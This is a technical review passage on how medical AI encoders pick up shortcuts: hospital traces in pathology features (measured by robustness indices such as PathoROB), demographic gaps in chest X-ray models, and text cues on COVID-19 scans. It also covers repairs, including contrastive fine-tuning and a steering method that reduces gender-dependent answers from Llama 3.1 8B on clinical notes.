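The first widely used measure comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five hospitals, and computed features with ten public encoders. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is

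R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts summed over all patches. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on the features could identify the hospital 93 to 99 per cent of the time, and did so more accurately than it identified the cancer type.

Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the hospital count in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio, which pulls the index towards 1. PathoROB, a larger benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in June 2026, excludes these neighbours. Its index is SO / (SO + OS), where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both properties, 6 share only the cancer type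 and 14 share only the hospital, the old index is 36/44 = 0.82 and the new one is 6/20 = 0.30.

PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes from 34 hospitals. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-developed it, all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits, and their features revealed the hospital with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. Larger encoders with more varied training data did best, as did those trained on images paired with text. The benefit of text is surprising because caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to file processing in ordinary photographs. One possible reason is that pathology reports describe the tissue and include little about the scanner.

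An average can hide the patches most at risk. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore gave each patch its own score. It compares the patch's distance to its nearest SO neighbours with its distance to its nearest OS neighbours, and is negative when the OS neighbours are closer. These are some of their results for Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images that are either normal or contain tumour:

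| Encoder | Tumour accuracy (%) | Hospital accuracy (%) | Median score | Patches with a score of zero or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.19 | 9.2 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

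Tumour accuracy is a poor measure of the problem. Hibou-L separates tumour from normal tissue very well, yet it places almost every patch closer to the other tissue type from its own hospital than to its own type from other hospitals. Its accuracy stays high because a patch's nearest neighbours usually share both its tissue type and its hospital.

DINOv2-B, in the last row, was not trained specifically on pathology, but its median score is higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Pre-training on slides improved tumour recognition, but in many encoders it apparently strengthened the hospital traces even more.

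### When a diagnosis depends on the hospital

Features can encode the hospital without causing harm, because a final layer can give them no weight, as DFR did with neurons that detected only coloured patches on skin. To show that a prediction depends on the hospital, researchers have to examine the classifier's errors, or change the hospital's trace and see whether the prediction changes.

De Jong and colleagues traced each of their classifier's errors to the neighbours that caused it, which was possible because the classifier assigns a patch to the most common class among its nearest neighbours. They restricted this test to breast and colon cancer, the two types with slides from all five hospitals. If the hospital didn't matter, one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 more than 95 per cent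 of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch.

This is good evidence that the classifier uses hospital information, but a nearest-neighbour classifier is the worst case because, unlike logistic regression, it cannot ignore any part of the features. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression also tended to fail on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital, though some of those patches may just be hard to classify.

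In one PathoROB example that BIFOLD describes, a trained classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Grisi and colleagues report that linear probes lost less accuracy to such shortcuts when the encoder's median score was higher. Scanning the same slides on different machines is the cleanest test, since nothing about the patient changes. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study that did this. The models ranked cases about as well on every scanner, but their predicted probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across a threshold for treatment or further tests.

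### Repairs and new hospitals

The simplest fixes do not change the encoder. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard, and batch correction removes average differences between hospitals from the features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues combined the two and still found drops in performance across hospitals.

Changing the encoder seems to work better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The improvement held at the five hospitals in Camelyon, none of which had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's features matched the hospitals with a score of 0.46 and the presence of tumour with a score of 0.00, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.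 Afterwards the scores were 0.01 and 0.67. Fine-tuning was less successful for the older Phikon, whose index on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

Filiot and colleagues work for a company, Waiv, and had not disclosed their method as of September 2026. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, is public. It uses a dataset in which laboratories prepared closely matching sections of the same tissue with 13 stains and scanned them on seven machines. Each training step works as follows:

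1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Take a patch from one combination, and train the encoder to pick out the patch from the same location among the 900 from the other combination.
3. Repeat for every patch, in both directions.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match. The training changes the encoder through LoRA and needs no diagnoses. The two methods reached similar PathoROB scores on the five encoders they have in common:

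| Encoder | Before | After Filiot and colleagues' method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores are slightly optimistic because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. A separate test used stains and scanners left out of training. Across scanners, the encoders found the matching patch among 256 candidates 75 to 98 per cent of the time before the repair and over 99 per cent afterwards. Across stains, the range rose from 56–83 to 88–93 per cent. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show whether the results hold for new patients.

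Neither method seems to reduce accuracy much. With SPECTRA, all seven encoders improved on average at predicting gene activity and at classifying whole slides, though the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several of them. On PathoROB's own classes, accuracy changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points, so a large gain in the index doesn't guarantee better diagnosis. PathoROB balances its classes across hospitals, so a hospital shortcut helps a classifier little there. Both methods should help more when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data.

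Matched patches also cannot correct for differences in patient mix. They train an encoder to ignore variation in stain and scanner, but if one hospital's patients are older or sicker, the tissue itself differs.

A developer can also add variety to the target data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* studied soft-tissue tumours and found that several encoders performed fairly well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Such slides act as counterexamples. Without them, problems remain common. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on three pathology datasets and found that performance dropped on external data.

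### Chest X-rays and groups of patients

An encoder can also carry information about the patients themselves. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined an encoder that Google pre-trained on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They compared it with a standard network that was also pre-trained on ordinary photographs but then fine-tuned on CheXpert, the American dataset used for the test.

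They tested whether patients of different sex or race were distributed differently along the three directions in which each model's features varied most. These directions mainly reflect disease. The differences were significant in 10 of 12 comparisons for Google's encoder and in 4 of 12 for the fine-tuned network.

The researchers then trained three classifiers on the encoder's frozen features. At recognising X-rays with no finding, the classifiers performed 6.8 to 7.8 per cent worse for women than their average over all groups. At recognising pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), they performed 10.7 to 11.6 per cent below average for Black patients. The fine-tuned network had smaller gaps. It recognised 78 per cent of women's X-rays with no finding and 82 per cent of men's, a gap of 4 points, compared with 6 to 9 points for the three classifiers.

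These results show that the features encode sex and race and that the classifiers work less well for some groups, but they don't show that the encoding causes the worse performance. The encoder might instead represent disease less well in patients who were rare in its training data, which Glocker and colleagues could not examine. The two models also differ in architecture and in whether the features were frozen. Because Google provided only the features and not the weights, developers could try to repair the final layer, with a method such as MARLA, but could not fine-tune the encoder.

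### Text on COVID-19 scans

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced a medical classifier's errors to its encoder. They recreated conditions early in the pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce. Their training set combined 2,552 scans without COVID-19 from a large American collection with 440 scans, 272 of them positive, from a mixed collection on GitHub. The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions.

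The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It made no mistakes on the American scans but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative GitHub scans. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub scans, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions. In the examples they show, PubMedCLIP's features for two positive scans were similar largely because both scans had text printed on them. The shortcut apparently came from both the encoder, whose features respond strongly to text, and the target data, in which the GitHub collection, and so its annotations, correlated with COVID-19.

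However, BiLRP explains why the encoder treats images as similar, not the classifier's decisions, and the researchers did not remove the text from the X-rays to see whether the diagnosis changed. They did test the effect of text on photographs of trucks, using a classifier built on ordinary CLIP, which also relies on text. Pasting a logo onto every picture lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text raised accuracy with the logo to 85.0 per cent. They did not test this repair on the X-rays, so it is unknown whether it would reduce the false alarms.

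### Steering a model that reads clinical notes

Testing whether a prediction uses an attribute is much easier with text, because a researcher can change one word. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries indicated each of 16 diseases. They asked twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. The answer changed in 9.7 per cent of cases for gout and 53.5 per cent for high blood pressure. Since they had not fine-tuned the model on these notes, its sensitivity to gender must come from earlier training. Some answers may have changed because the model was confused, since the notes stayed the same and any that used "he" or "she" would contradict one of the two prompts.

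Their repair, published in October 2026, changes neither the weights nor the notes. At each layer, it computes a margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and compares an early layer with the last one:

1. If the two layers favour different answers, leave the answer alone.
2. If they agree and the margin has grown clearly, push the model further towards that answer.
3. If both favour "yes" but the margin has not grown clearly, push towards "no".
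4. Otherwise, leave the answer alone.

The push changes the final margin m to m + 2αe, where α sets the strength of the push and e is the early margin, with its sign reversed in the third case. Suppose the early margin is 2, the final margin is 1.8 and α is 0.5. Because the margin has not grown, e is −2. The new margin is therefore 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

The steering rule corrected 17.7 per cent of the model's errors and made 1.3 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings made more answers wrong than it corrected. The steering rule does not refer to gender, but it corrected 19.8 per cent of the errors that depended on gender and only 4.9 per cent of the others. An equal push towards the right answer corrected both kinds at about the same rate, so gender-dependent errors were not easier to correct in general.

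Overall, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent. For high blood pressure it fell to 38.0 per cent, but for two of the 16 diseases it rose by more than three percentage points. On a second collection of patient records, with the same settings, the overall share fell from 37.2 to 33.9 per cent. The method did better on a different shortcut, in which the model inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol and smoking. Removing those mentions changed 31.7 per cent of the answers before steering and 16.8 per cent afterwards.
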